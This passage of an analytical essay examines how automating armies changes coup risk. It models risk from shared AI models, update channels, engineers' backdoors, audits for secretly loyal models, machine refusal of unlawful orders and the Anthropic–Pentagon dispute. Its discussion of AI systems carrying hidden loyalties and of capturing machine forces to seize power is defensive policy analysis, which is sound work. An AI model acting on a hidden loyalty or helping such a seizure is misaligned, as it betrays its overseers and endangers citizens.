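|---|---|---|---|
| Rival forces | Their members expect to lose from a coup, so they fight | No | An instruction to resist, or a separate authority who can order it |
| Presidential guard | It blocks the way to the ruler and owes its position to him | It still blocks the way but owes him nothing | Control over whoever holds the guard's credentials |
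| Loyalty-based promotion | Officers would lose their posts under a new ruler | Only for commanders, engineers and auditors | Careful choice of those few people |
| Pay and privileges | Officers would lose them too | Only for the same few people | Larger rewards for each of them |
| Informers | Plotters don't know whom they can trust | Less, because plots need fewer people | Access logs, audits, and machines that report suspicious orders |
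| Rotation | It separates commanders from soldiers who would follow them | No, but engineers learn a system's weaknesses | Frequent changes of keys and access |

### Rival forces with nothing to lose

De Bruin found that rival forces protect a ruler mainly because their members have reasons to resist a coup. A guardsman, for instance, expects the plotters to disband his unit. Drones have no such reason to resist, so unless its instructions cover a coup, a machine force that the plotters haven't captured will stay in its base, like a garrison whose commander is waiting to see who wins.

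Suppose a state has three automated forces, and plotters have an independent 5% chance of capturing each one in a given year. If the forces they fail to capture will fight them, they need two of the three, and the yearly risk of a successful coup is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%.

If the other forces stay idle, capturing any one of them is enough, and the risk is

1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%.

With one undivided force, the risk of a coup would have been 5%. Splitting the machines into three forces without arranging for them to resist a coup nearly triples that risk, because the plotters get three chances instead of one.

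A ruler could set machine forces to guard against each other with a standing instruction, for example that each must attack any other that moves on the palace without authorization. Nobody could bribe or frighten the machines out of obeying. But they would have to tell a coup from a genuine emergency, and a mistake could start a battle in the capital. When Hafez al-Asad and his brother had rival units in Damascus in 1984, the standoff lasted long enough for the two men to meet and settle it, but machines with orders to attack might have started fighting on the first night.

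A separate person could instead hold the credentials for the second force and decide whether it should fight. Resistance then depends on that person's incentives, as it did with human commanders. He will resist if he expects to lose from the coup or believes it is wrong, but may not if the plotters offer him enough, as Sudan's generals did when they shared power with Dagalo in 2019.

### Components that several forces share

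The 0.7% figure also depends on the forces failing independently. Suppose all three use the same AI model, and there is a 3% chance that someone captures all of them through it. The risk rises to

0.03 + 0.97 × 0.007 = 3.7%,

about five times what it was. This is a shared failure, and adding more forces hardly helps. With five forces, of which plotters need three, the risk would be about 0.1% if they had nothing in common, but 3.1% if they had the same model. Halving the chance that someone captures the model would do more, cutting the risk with three forces to 2.2%.

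Buying from separate suppliers prevents a dishonest executive at one company from capturing every force. But Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn in a report for Forethought that if the suppliers all use AI from one project to design their machines, that project could still subvert everything they make. They therefore recommend that several AI projects provide the systems that design the machines and the systems that pilot them.

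Update channels matter for the same reason. An update can change what a machine does after it has passed its tests, so anyone who can send one to all three forces can capture all three. They need not break in by force. *Military AI needs guardrails* (Defense One, 2025), by a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, describes how the Chinese hacking campaign Volt Typhoon used the stolen credentials of legitimate users. The official argues that hackers could use the same technique against the military's AI systems and the companies that train them.

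The United States already buys military AI from several companies. In May 2026 it cleared eight of them to work on classified networks, according to Fudan University, which cites Breaking Defense. The official aim was to avoid "AI vendor lock" (dependence on one supplier) rather than to prevent coups. Having eight suppliers would give much less protection against a coup if their systems all took instructions through one server.

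### A guard without guardsmen

Matthews found that presidential guards roughly halve the chance that plotters capture the ruler. A guard made of machines could still block the way to his office, and it wouldn't fall asleep or take bribes. But whoever held its credentials could turn it on the ruler without persuading anyone else. General Tchiani needed willing guardsmen to detain President Bazoum, whereas he could have ordered a machine guard to do it with his credentials alone.

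A machine guard would also have given Bazoum an advantage. He left Tchiani in command while he was shrinking the guard. If the guard had been machines, he could have cancelled Tchiani's credentials in a minute and told him afterwards, which would have been safer than dismissing a man surrounded by his own troops.

However many machine guards watch each other, a person still has to hold the power to cancel their credentials, and that person can take the guard away from the president. If the president holds it himself, he becomes a more valuable prisoner, because his captors could force him to enter a password. It is probably safest to also require approval from a second person outside the palace, whom the plotters would have to capture at the same time.

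### Loyalty, pay and informers

One of the tightest limits on loyalty-based promotion is that a small trusted community can't supply a whole army, as Quinlivan pointed out. Automation removes this limit. If an automated division needs only a few dozen credential holders, one extended family could supply them. A ruler who trusts very few people could then have a large army that he trusts completely, which Saddam Hussein and Hafez al-Asad never had.

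A ruler can give his cousins the keys to the machines, but they may not be able to build or repair them. The engineers who can are like the capable vizier in Egorov and Sonin's model, because they understand better than anyone else whether a betrayal would work. A good software engineer can also find work abroad more easily than a colonel who has only commanded infantry, and Zakharov thought such outside options made skilled subordinates less loyal. Even if loyal people hold the keys, the ruler may have no way of knowing what the engineers have hidden in the software.

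A ruler can pay each person much more when fewer people need to be paid. A budget of $100 million would give 10,000 officers $10,000 each, or 50 credential holders $2 million each. But an engineer who is the only person able to keep the update system running can also ask for more, and the ruler can't easily replace him. He could threaten the ruler on his own, whereas the officers Collier and Hoeffler describe could extort money because they might launch a coup together.

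Informers become less useful because a small plot is less likely to run into one. If a third of the people plotters might approach are informers, a plot that needs two people avoids them 44% of the time, compared with 13% for the five-person plot in the earlier example. To bring the two-person plot's chance down to 13%, nearly two-thirds of the credential holders would have to be informers.

Computers can do some of the work of informers. A log can record every login and order, and Forethought recommends reviewing these records over long periods because each step of a plot may look innocent on its own. It also suggests that AI systems should alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. These safeguards fail if engineers can edit the logs or if the alerts go to the person planning the coup.

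### Rotating access

Rotating generals between robot brigades achieves little, because machines don't grow loyal to a commander. But an engineer who has worked on one system for ten years knows its weaknesses, and may have left himself a backdoor that would still be there after he was rotated to another post.

A state therefore has to rotate the access itself. A key stolen at a random moment works for a year on average if the state changes keys every two years, but only about twelve hours if it changes them daily. Officers can't change posts every day, so in this respect rotation could work much better with machines. It won't stop an intruder who steals each new key as it appears, or an insider whose job is to issue them.

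Forethought recommends guarding against backdoors by dividing an AI system's development among teams, so that no team controls every stage, and by having several people review all the code. The security measures it recommends also have to work against the AI company's most senior executives, who are most able to demand an exception.

### Would the army still fight worse?

Of Talmadge's four areas, automation would probably help most with promotion. A machine can be both capable and obedient, so a ruler doesn't need to fill his ranks with incompetent soldiers to feel safe. He might still have to choose between loyalty and skill when picking the few people who command and maintain the machines.

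Training should also suffer less, because machines can do much of their practice in simulation and every copy of a model has the skills of the original. But simulation has limits, as Parnas argued about missile defence, so an army that never exercised in the field could still fail unexpectedly in a war.

Command and information would improve much less, because the separation that protects forces from plotters also makes them worse at fighting together. If drones from one supplier can't pass targets directly to guns from another, a person has to relay the positions, and by then the enemy may have moved. Separate forces can also attack each other by mistake, as Zaire's did, and drones could do the same if they can't recognize another supplier's vehicles.

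A common network would solve these problems, but it would also be a component that all the forces share. Assume that it carries the 3% risk in the earlier example, so that linked forces face a coup risk of 3.7% and separate ones 0.7%. Assume too, as in the earlier example of a country with a dangerous neighbour, that the army that fights better has a 2% risk of defeat and the other 8%. If either a coup or a defeat removes the ruler, his chances of surviving the year are

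- linked forces: 0.963 × 0.98 = 0.944
- separate forces: 0.993 × 0.92 = 0.914

and he should link them. If keeping the forces apart raised the risk of defeat only to 4%, he would be safer with separate ones. The break-even point is about 5%.

Rulers with automated armies therefore still face a trade-off between preventing coups and winning wars. Coup-proofing weakens an automated army because its systems don't work well together, rather than because of how the ruler treats his officers. The loss may well be smaller than in a human army, since engineers can define exactly what two systems may exchange, while it is much harder to control what two colonels tell each other.

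Military planners already want machines that work together. A US Senate committee has proposed a single command for robots and autonomous systems, responsible for interoperability, joint training, doctrine and operational use, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A single command makes sense for fighting a war, but whether it raises the risk of a coup depends on how much access its head would have to all the machines at once.

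### Protecting the constitution as well as the ruler

These methods protect whoever is in power. A constitutional state must also be able to stop its own president, who may well be the most likely plotter once machines have replaced soldiers. A dictator can give the second set of credentials to his cousin, but a constitutional state would want someone the president can't dismiss to hold them.

Forethought suggests two ways to prevent one person from directing enough machines to stage a coup. One is to give many lower-ranking officers a small group of machines each, so that a general can command a large force only through human subordinates. This restores much of the protection of a human army, because a president would again need many people to obey him. The other is to let the machines operate as one large force but require several people to approve its orders, with more approvals for bigger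 changes to its objectives. A court might also be able to veto unlawful orders.

Requiring approvals slows an army down and may stop it from acting at all. Suppose three officials can approve orders. Each has a 5% chance of helping plotters and a 10% chance of being dead or out of reach when an enemy attacks.

| Approvals needed | Chance that plotters can get them | Chance that a lawful order lacks them |
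|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 14.3% | 0.1% |
| Any two | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.01% | 27.1% |

Requiring two approvals seems a sensible compromise with these invented numbers. A state could also let machines shoot down incoming missiles without approval, but require approvals before the machines enter the capital. This answers much of the objection about speed, since a self-coup seldom requires a decision within seconds. It works less well in a long war on the country's own territory, where forces may routinely move through the capital.

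The table also assumes that the officials decide independently. If the president appoints all three, he may choose people who will all say yes, which gives them a shared weakness, like machines that run the same software. The number of approvals matters less than whether different institutions choose the officials.

An off-switch is simpler. Forethought proposes a remote switch under human control that doesn't rely on the AI model's own judgment, so that it would work even if the model were secretly loyal to someone else. But plotters who captured one force and the switches for the other two could turn off everything that might resist them. Each force therefore needs its own switch, with a different holder.

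Some of these controls are in the draft defence bill that proposes a robotics command. The Arms Control Association says the bill would require autonomous weapons to let operators supervise them, intervene, shut them down and take manual control, and to record how they select targets. The bill would also bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. These rules would help more against a hacker or a malfunction than against a self-coup, because the commanders and operators who would have these powers answer to the president.

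The rules are not yet law. The House passed its bill in July 2026, but the Senate had not voted on its version by mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Negotiators had yet to resolve differences between the two, including the robotics command, and both bills expire if Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027.

### Audits for secret loyalties

An audit for secret loyalties checks whether an AI model has hidden aims. Forethought wants auditors to have access to the model's inner workings, its training data, the code that trained it and the full history of changes to that code. Without that access, auditors can only observe the model's behavior, and a secretly loyal model would behave well until whoever it served ordered it to act.

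A second audit helps only if it can fail in different ways from the first. If each of two audits misses a secret loyalty 20% of the time for unrelated reasons, both miss it 4% of the time. But if both use the same method, the second may miss everything the first missed. A state that buys from several suppliers should therefore also use auditors with different methods.

An audit also goes out of date. Engineers can take a digital fingerprint of a model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model, and check it regularly. This catches secret tampering, but ordinary updates also change the fingerprint, so each update needs its own audit. According to The Wire's *Why Pentagon's Blacklisting of Claude Exposes a Vacuum in International Humanitarian Law*, no existing legal framework accounts for a system that may behave very differently in an operation than it did under review.

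### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

Machines that refused unlawful orders would come closest to replacing the soldier who won't fire on a crowd. But because nearly all orders are lawful, most refusals could be mistakes. Suppose one order in 10,000 is part of a coup, and the machines refuse 95% of such orders and 1% of lawful ones. Out of 10,000 orders, they would refuse about one that was part of a coup and 100 lawful ones. Officers who saw that 99% of refusals were mistakes would demand a way to override the machines, and whoever controlled the override could use it to stage a coup.

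The machines would also need a way to interpret unclear laws, and Forethought sees a danger in every option it considers:

- If they follow what the author of a rule intended, the author can have intentions that nobody else knows about.
- If they defer to a committee or a court, its members could stage a coup themselves. People would ignore a supreme court that suddenly claimed to run the government, but machines that always deferred to it would not.
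- If they rely on their own reading of the text, a clever lawyer may find a loophole that no one foresaw.

It recommends finding as many difficult cases as possible in advance and testing both the rules and the machines on them. This is sensible, but a plotter can also search for difficult cases and needs to find only one that the testers missed.

Forethought tentatively suggests the simpler rule that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens at home, and that only human soldiers should deal with an uprising. A machine would have to judge where it is and whom it is aiming at, which is much easier than judging whether an emergency decree is valid. This rule would block the most direct form of self-coup. But the machines also couldn't defend an elected government against rebel soldiers, so the state would still need human troops willing to resist a coup. That is probably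 a good trade-off for a democracy with little history of coups, though a government in a coup-prone country such as Niger might disagree.

### When a supplier refuses

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has had a public dispute with the Pentagon over who may limit the US military's use of AI. In a January 2026 memo, the Pentagon insisted on using commercial AI in any way American law allowed, regardless of the manufacturers' policies, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026). Anthropic wouldn't let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. An unnamed senior official said that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to drop their usual guardrails for Pentagon work.

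Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which in practice bars defence contractors from doing business with it. Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (2026) notes that the government usually reserves this label for foreign adversaries.

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon's position was that obeying the law is the government's job and doesn't need to be part of a supplier's code, according to *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Castro, 2026). The Pentagon did not claim a right to break the law, and nobody involved was arguing about coups. This position is reasonable as long as people carry out the orders, because they can refuse an illegal one. In an automated force, a legal limit that isn't in the code depends entirely on the few people who give the orders.

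The courts have disagreed about the case. In August a federal court in California ruled that one version of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld another version by two votes to one. The majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations (quoted in Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and 17 former national security officials supported the request. The government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

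The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The appeals court still thought it enough of a risk that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's law firm commentary *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Someone worried about secret loyalties would share that concern about any supplier. But the court also counted it against Anthropic that the model had reportedly refused some of the government's tasks, although the company later fixed the problem. A person ordering a self-coup would see a machine's refusal to take part as the same kind of fault.

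Forethought had argued that some safeguards would be hard to remove because a government can't change a supplier's terms of service on its own. In this dispute the government didn't change Anthropic's terms, but it penalized the company and had other suppliers to turn to. So while having several suppliers makes it harder for a company to capture the armed forces, it also makes it easier for a president to replace a company that refuses him.

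A law requiring a minimum set of refusals from every supplier would avoid this problem. It would also answer the complaint in The Wire that corporate safety teams now make important decisions about warfare without a democratic mandate. But legislatures often lack the access and expertise to check how a government uses AI, as Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out. Companies can't easily check either, because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data.

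A president can also weaken a law without repealing it. The Senate's draft would make the Pentagon's testing office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work as intended, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. There may be ordinary reasons for the cut, but the office would struggle to do more work with a third of its budget. A president who planned to seize power could also safely support audits if he appointed the auditors.

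Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove many safeguards, but expects the safeguards to stop opportunists. That is plausible, though nobody knows how many leaders are opportunists. Removing safeguards also takes time and attracts attention, which gives opponents a warning that Bazoum never got from his guard. The warning helps only if some opponents can still stop the machines.

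## Does the coup trap persist as machines replace soldiers?

Forethought doesn't expect full automation to happen overnight, and until it is complete, officers still command troops and can see that they will soon lose them. General Tchiani was in a similar position in July 2023, when he reportedly faced retirement within days of overthrowing President Bazoum of Niger. A ruler who automates his army threatens nearly all his commanders, not just one. We therefore have to ask whether the ruler would survive the changeover before asking whether automation ends the coup trap.

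### When rulers remove their officers

The closest evidence comes from purges, in which a ruler dismisses, demotes or arrests officers who might overthrow him. *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth, 2016) argues that rulers purge when the danger of a coup is temporarily low, because at other times a purge can set off the coup it was meant to prevent. In 1999, for example, Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Musharraf's supporters refused to obey the new chief, and within 17 hours they had taken the country's main state buildings and arrested both the new chief and Sharif.

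In Sudduth's model, a coup would succeed with probability p₁ if the officers acted now, and with probability p₂ if they waited and the ruler left them alone. A purge of size c cuts their later chance to p₂ / (1 + c). They put up with the purge as long as

p₂ / (1 + c) ≥ p₁.

Suppose a coup would succeed 20% of the time today, but the officers expect their chance to recover to 40%. The ruler can set c as high as 1, which cancels the recovery by halving their later chance to 20%, and they will still wait. If he sets c any higher, they strike at once.

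Officers also strike if they expect to grow weaker for some other reason (p₁ > p₂), even if the ruler does nothing. This case is the most like automation, since officers who see robots coming expect to lose power. A ruler could try to buy them off, but Sudduth cites earlier theory in which bargaining breaks down if power shifts far and fast enough.

Sudduth tested the argument on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003, using news reports to identify purges. She did not count officers dismissed for incompetence or punished for fighting against the ruler's own coup. Purges occurred in 320 of the 3,200 years of rule in the data. For about their first two years, dictators who had come to power in a coup were less likely than other new dictators to lose power in one. They were also more likely to purge their officers for about the first five years.

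Her explanation is that a successful coup shows everyone how many armed men support the new ruler, so anyone who dislikes him expects little help. Gaafar Nimeiry took power in Sudan in 1969 and within months dismissed three of his fellow plotters from their posts. One of them, Major el Atta, organized a coup against him, but other officers refused to join, and el Atta was among the plotters killed for it.

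Sudduth's finding may be compatible with the coup trap, though the two seem to conflict. Studies of the trap mostly look at the five or ten years after a coup, and she found that the new ruler's risk starts low but rises quickly. A coup could well make another less likely for two years but more likely over ten. Her result does count against the idea that leftover factions are most dangerous in the first months, unless early purges keep them quiet.

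That possibility is also the main weakness in her evidence. New rulers purge in the same years that they seldom lose power, so the purges may cause the low risk rather than result from it. Sudduth assumes that purges take time to weaken the officers, as Musharraf's case suggests. She also found that rulers purged more often, and removed more senior officers, when their predicted risk of a successful coup was below the usual level for their country. But the prediction depends partly on how the ruler came to power and how long he had held it, so this test partly repeats the earlier one.

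In *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) put more weight on fear. They argue that leaders concentrate power to reduce a threat from insiders, and liberalize when the public is the greater threat. Both accounts could be right, since a ruler may most want to weaken his officers when they are strong but dare to do it only when they are weak.

### After a failed coup

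A ruler who survives a coup attempt may have a similar opportunity. *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships* (Koga 2013), Sudduth's dissertation under her earlier name, argues that a failed coup also temporarily makes it harder for officers to coordinate. A failed coup can expose disloyal officers, and it gives the ruler an excuse to act against others.

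*Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, by Artem Kyzym, applies this reasoning to rival forces. Kyzym used new data on coups and counterbalancing to compare how dictators changed their security forces after a failed coup with how other dictators changed theirs. In an invented example, if the first group added 0.5 forces on average and the second added 0.2 over the same period, the estimated effect of a failed coup would be 0.3 additional forces. The effect Kyzym found was statistically significant but moderate.

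This method assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without the failed coup. That may not hold, because a ruler's existing plan for a new guard may have provoked the coup attempt. Kyzym's examples from Sierra Leone and Turkey show that the explanation is plausible, but not how often it applies.

De Bruin found more coup attempts in the year after a ruler creates a rival force. But coups cluster in time, so if rulers do build these forces after failed coups, some of those extra attempts would probably have happened anyway.

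A ruler who has just won or survived a coup may therefore have the best chance to begin replacing soldiers with machines. But an automated force may take years to buy and test, far longer than it takes to dismiss a general. If his advantage lasts about two years, he could lose it when only half the army has been replaced.

Automation also differs from a purge in who benefits. When a ruler dismisses a general, another officer gets the job and has a reason to support the decision. If machines replace the general's whole division, nobody in the army gets a promotion. Officers who would have abandoned a purged colleague may then stand together, unless the ruler can persuade most of them that their own units are safe.

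### The officers' last chance

An invented example shows how the prospect of replacement changes the officers' decision. They gain 10 from a successful coup and lose 5 from a failed one. Their present position is worth 3 to them, but they will have nothing once machines replace them.

| Chance that a coup succeeds | Value of a coup | If they expect to keep their position (worth 3) | If they expect replacement (worth 0) |
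|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1 | They hold back | They attempt a coup |
| 0.3 | 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5 | They hold back | They hold back |

If a coup would have a 40% chance of success, the officers stay loyal only until they learn that the ruler plans to replace them. If he first cuts their chance below one in three, say to 30%, they will let him replace them. Sudduth's model has no such threshold, because officers who fail lose only their influence, which they would also lose by being replaced, so any chance of success makes a coup worth attempting. A ruler who can punish failed plotters more severely can therefore replace other officers more safely.

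The cut from 40% to 30% is the difficult step. Officers who understand its purpose will attempt a coup before it happens, since a coup is still worth 1 to them and waiting will leave them with nothing. The ruler must either act when they are already weak, perhaps because he has just defeated a coup, or hide what he is doing. Sudduth points out that purges are usually public. Kim Jong-un, for example, dismissed his powerful uncle at a party meeting. Automation may be easier to disguise. A ruler can buy robots for a foreign war and only later decide who will hold the credentials. Officers may welcome the purchase because it saves their soldiers' lives.

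He could also proceed in stages. Suppose the officers' position falls from 3 to 2, then to 1 and finally to 0, while their chance of success falls from 40% to 35% after the first stage and to 30% after the second. A coup is then worth 1 before the first stage, 0.25 before the second and −0.5 before the third, always less than the position they would have after that stage. Officers who look only one stage ahead therefore never act, but those who foresee ending at 0 may act before the first stage, when a coup is still worth 1.

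Compensation could also work, if the ruler gives each officer something worth more than 1. He would have to pay in advance, because officers without troops can't force him to honor a promised pension.

The machines may also make power more valuable. If whoever rules after the changeover can expect to stay for life, a successful coup might be worth 20 instead of 10. A coup attempt with a 40% chance of success is then worth 5, more than the officers' present position, so they would attempt one even if the ruler did not plan to replace them. To replace them safely, he would have to cut their chance of success below 20%.

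But that prize goes mainly to whoever becomes ruler. A colonel who helps him may expect him to keep replacing soldiers with machines, and so expect to lose his command whether or not the coup succeeds. The plotters can promise to keep human soldiers, but once in power they would have the same reasons to replace them as the ruler they overthrew. The prospect of automation could therefore make a few generals more willing to stage a coup, but make the officers they need less willing to join.

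### What would remain of the trap?

If a ruler replaces all his soldiers with machines, a coup can still damage the legitimacy of whoever wins it. That matters only if people who think the winner has no right to rule can act against him. Soldiers are among those people in a human army, but in an automated force they are mainly the people who hold the credentials or maintain the machines.

Citizens can also put pressure on a new ruler. Dahl and Gleditsch (2023) argue that the threat of popular mobilization influences whether a coup leads to democracy or more autocracy. Protesters are less of a threat to a ruler whose machines won't refuse to fire on them, so he has less reason to offer reforms. His government could remain illegitimate for decades without another coup.

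Expectations about who would join a coup could matter more when only a few people control the force, because each person's decision counts for more. Suppose three people hold the credentials, and any two of them can command the force. One of them thinks that each of the others has an independent 30% chance of agreeing to a coup, so the chance that at least one will agree is 1 − 0.7² = 51%. He needs a chance of at least 60% to take the risk, so he stays loyal. Then he learns that officials in a similar position elsewhere have seized power, and he raises his estimate for each colleague to 40%. The chance that at least one will agree rises to 1 − 0.6² = 64%, and he goes ahead.

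Three people who work together can also learn about each other directly, so they may rely less on the example of an earlier coup than thousands of officers in distant garrisons do. It is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

The number of people a ruler depends on may matter for another reason. *Coups* (2025) extends selectorate theory, which explains politics by how many supporters a leader needs to stay in power. It identifies coups as more likely when that number is small or intermediate, near the size at which each supporter gets the least. As a rough illustration, suppose W supporters share private rewards worth 100, and a ruler with more supporters also provides better public services, worth W to each of them. Each then receives

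100 / W + W.

With 50 supporters, each gets 52. With 10, each gets only 20, but with 2, each gets 52 again. A ruler who automates his army and cuts the number of supporters he needs from 50 to 10 therefore leaves them much worse off, and those who remain are content only if he cuts the number much further. In this example, the danger of a coup is greatest partway through automation.

Army factions would mostly fade, because the winner could cancel the losers' credentials so that their machines stopped obeying them. Factions would survive on a smaller scale if separate people controlled separate forces, or if an engineer on the losing side had left a backdoor.

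The winner's own helpers might also form a faction. *To Purge or Not to Purge* (Goldring and Matthews, 2021) found that dictators are more likely to purge "first-generation" elites, who are powerful enough to bargain over their roles and have useful ties to other insiders. People who helped a ruler capture an automated force would also be dangerous because they would know how to do it again. If they expect a purge, they have a reason to act first, much as army officers do.

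A ruler might give all the credentials to members of his own ethnic group, but the officers he excluded would no longer have troops they could use to overthrow him or his successor. They could still join a rebellion, so their grievance might lead to a civil war instead of a coup.

Poverty and weak institutions would remain. Replacing a garrison with machines removes the risk that unpaid soldiers will mutiny, but an engineer with a falling salary can still sell a password. The LSE students found that rising poverty and higher military spending increase coup risk most sharply in countries between democracy and dictatorship. Such a country might have to spend much more on its military to buy the machines, and it would struggle to control who uses them. If its courts and parliament couldn't stop officers from seizing power, they probably couldn't enforce a rule that two people must approve every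 order.

### One last seizure, repeated seizures or ordinary coups

No data yet bear directly on which of these outcomes is most likely, because no country has automated its army. Each needs different assumptions.

| Outcome | What it assumes | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| One seizure ends the cycle | The winner controls every important force and can do without anyone able to betray him | A hidden flaw, an assassin, a foreign attack or the winner's death |
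| Whoever gains the credentials seizes power, again and again | The machines obey any holder, and new people keep getting access | A winner who secures the system, or technicians who refuse to serve him |
| Ordinary coups continue in poor states | Human units still decide who controls the capital | Machines cheap enough to replace those units |

Of the possible outcomes, an end to the cycle of coups would be the hardest to achieve. Forethought suggests that coup leaders might stay in power indefinitely by using AI systems to preserve and pursue their goals, and that they might effectively gain control of the rest of the world if the coup took place in the country leading AI development. But even a small yearly risk of losing power would make such a long rule unlikely. At a risk of 1% a year, a ruler has only a 37% chance of lasting a century (0.99¹⁰⁰). To have a 90% chance, he would need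 to cut the yearly risk to about 0.1%.

He would also face dangers other than coups. Koga cites a count of 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205, popular uprisings 32, assassins 20 and foreign intervention 16, and the other 30 lost power in transitions to democracy. Making coups harder may push rivals towards other methods. A study of autocracies between 1946 and 2010, summarized by PoliSciData, found that rivals turn from coups to assassination when a ruler's personal power is at its greatest. An automated bodyguard might stop most assassins, but the ruler will still die eventually. Unless his machines can govern without him, someone has to inherit the credentials, and the possible heirs have a strong incentive to fight over them.

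Repeated seizures of power are possible if the system never becomes secure. A machine that obeys anyone with the right password would obey a thief who stole it from the president. With a 10% yearly risk of losing the credentials, more than half of rulers would lose power within seven years. Repeated seizures differ from permanent rule only in the size of this yearly risk, so better security could lead to permanent rule instead.

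Repeated seizures of power would be a coup trap only if each one made the next more likely. If the risk stayed at 10% whatever had happened before, there would be no trap. The risk could rise if each seizure taught more people how to capture the machines, or if each winner dismissed the engineers who kept them secure. It could also fall, because a ruler who took power through a software flaw knows about it and has a strong reason to fix it, so later plotters might find the machines harder to capture.

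Predicting that ordinary coups will continue requires the fewest new assumptions, because they are already happening. *Coupvolution and Factors of Its Occurence in the Region of Sahel* (Fain, 2025) lists coups in Sudan in 2019 and Mali in 2020 and 2021 among the first of the recent wave. Africa had sixteen coup attempts between 2020 and 2024, nine of them successful, according to the Egmont Institute's *Security Force Assistance, Social Networks, Coups, and the Re-Ordering of Power Relations*.

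Many of these countries could probably afford some drones but not a whole automated army. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot cost $18 an hour to run in 2025, including its purchase price. That is about $158,000 a year for a robot on duty day and night, far more than a poor government pays a soldier. A few machines might still change who wins a coup. The Egmont Institute warns that foreign military aid can strengthen security forces against their own political leaders as well as against the enemy they share with the donor. If a foreign partner gives armed drones to one elite unit, its commander may need less help from other units to seize the capital, but he still needs soldiers to hold it.

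By the same estimate, mass production could bring the cost of a robot below $1 an hour, or $8,760 a year. Some governments that can't afford to replace their soldiers today might then try. When they began, their armies would still have officers who had recently overthrown a government.
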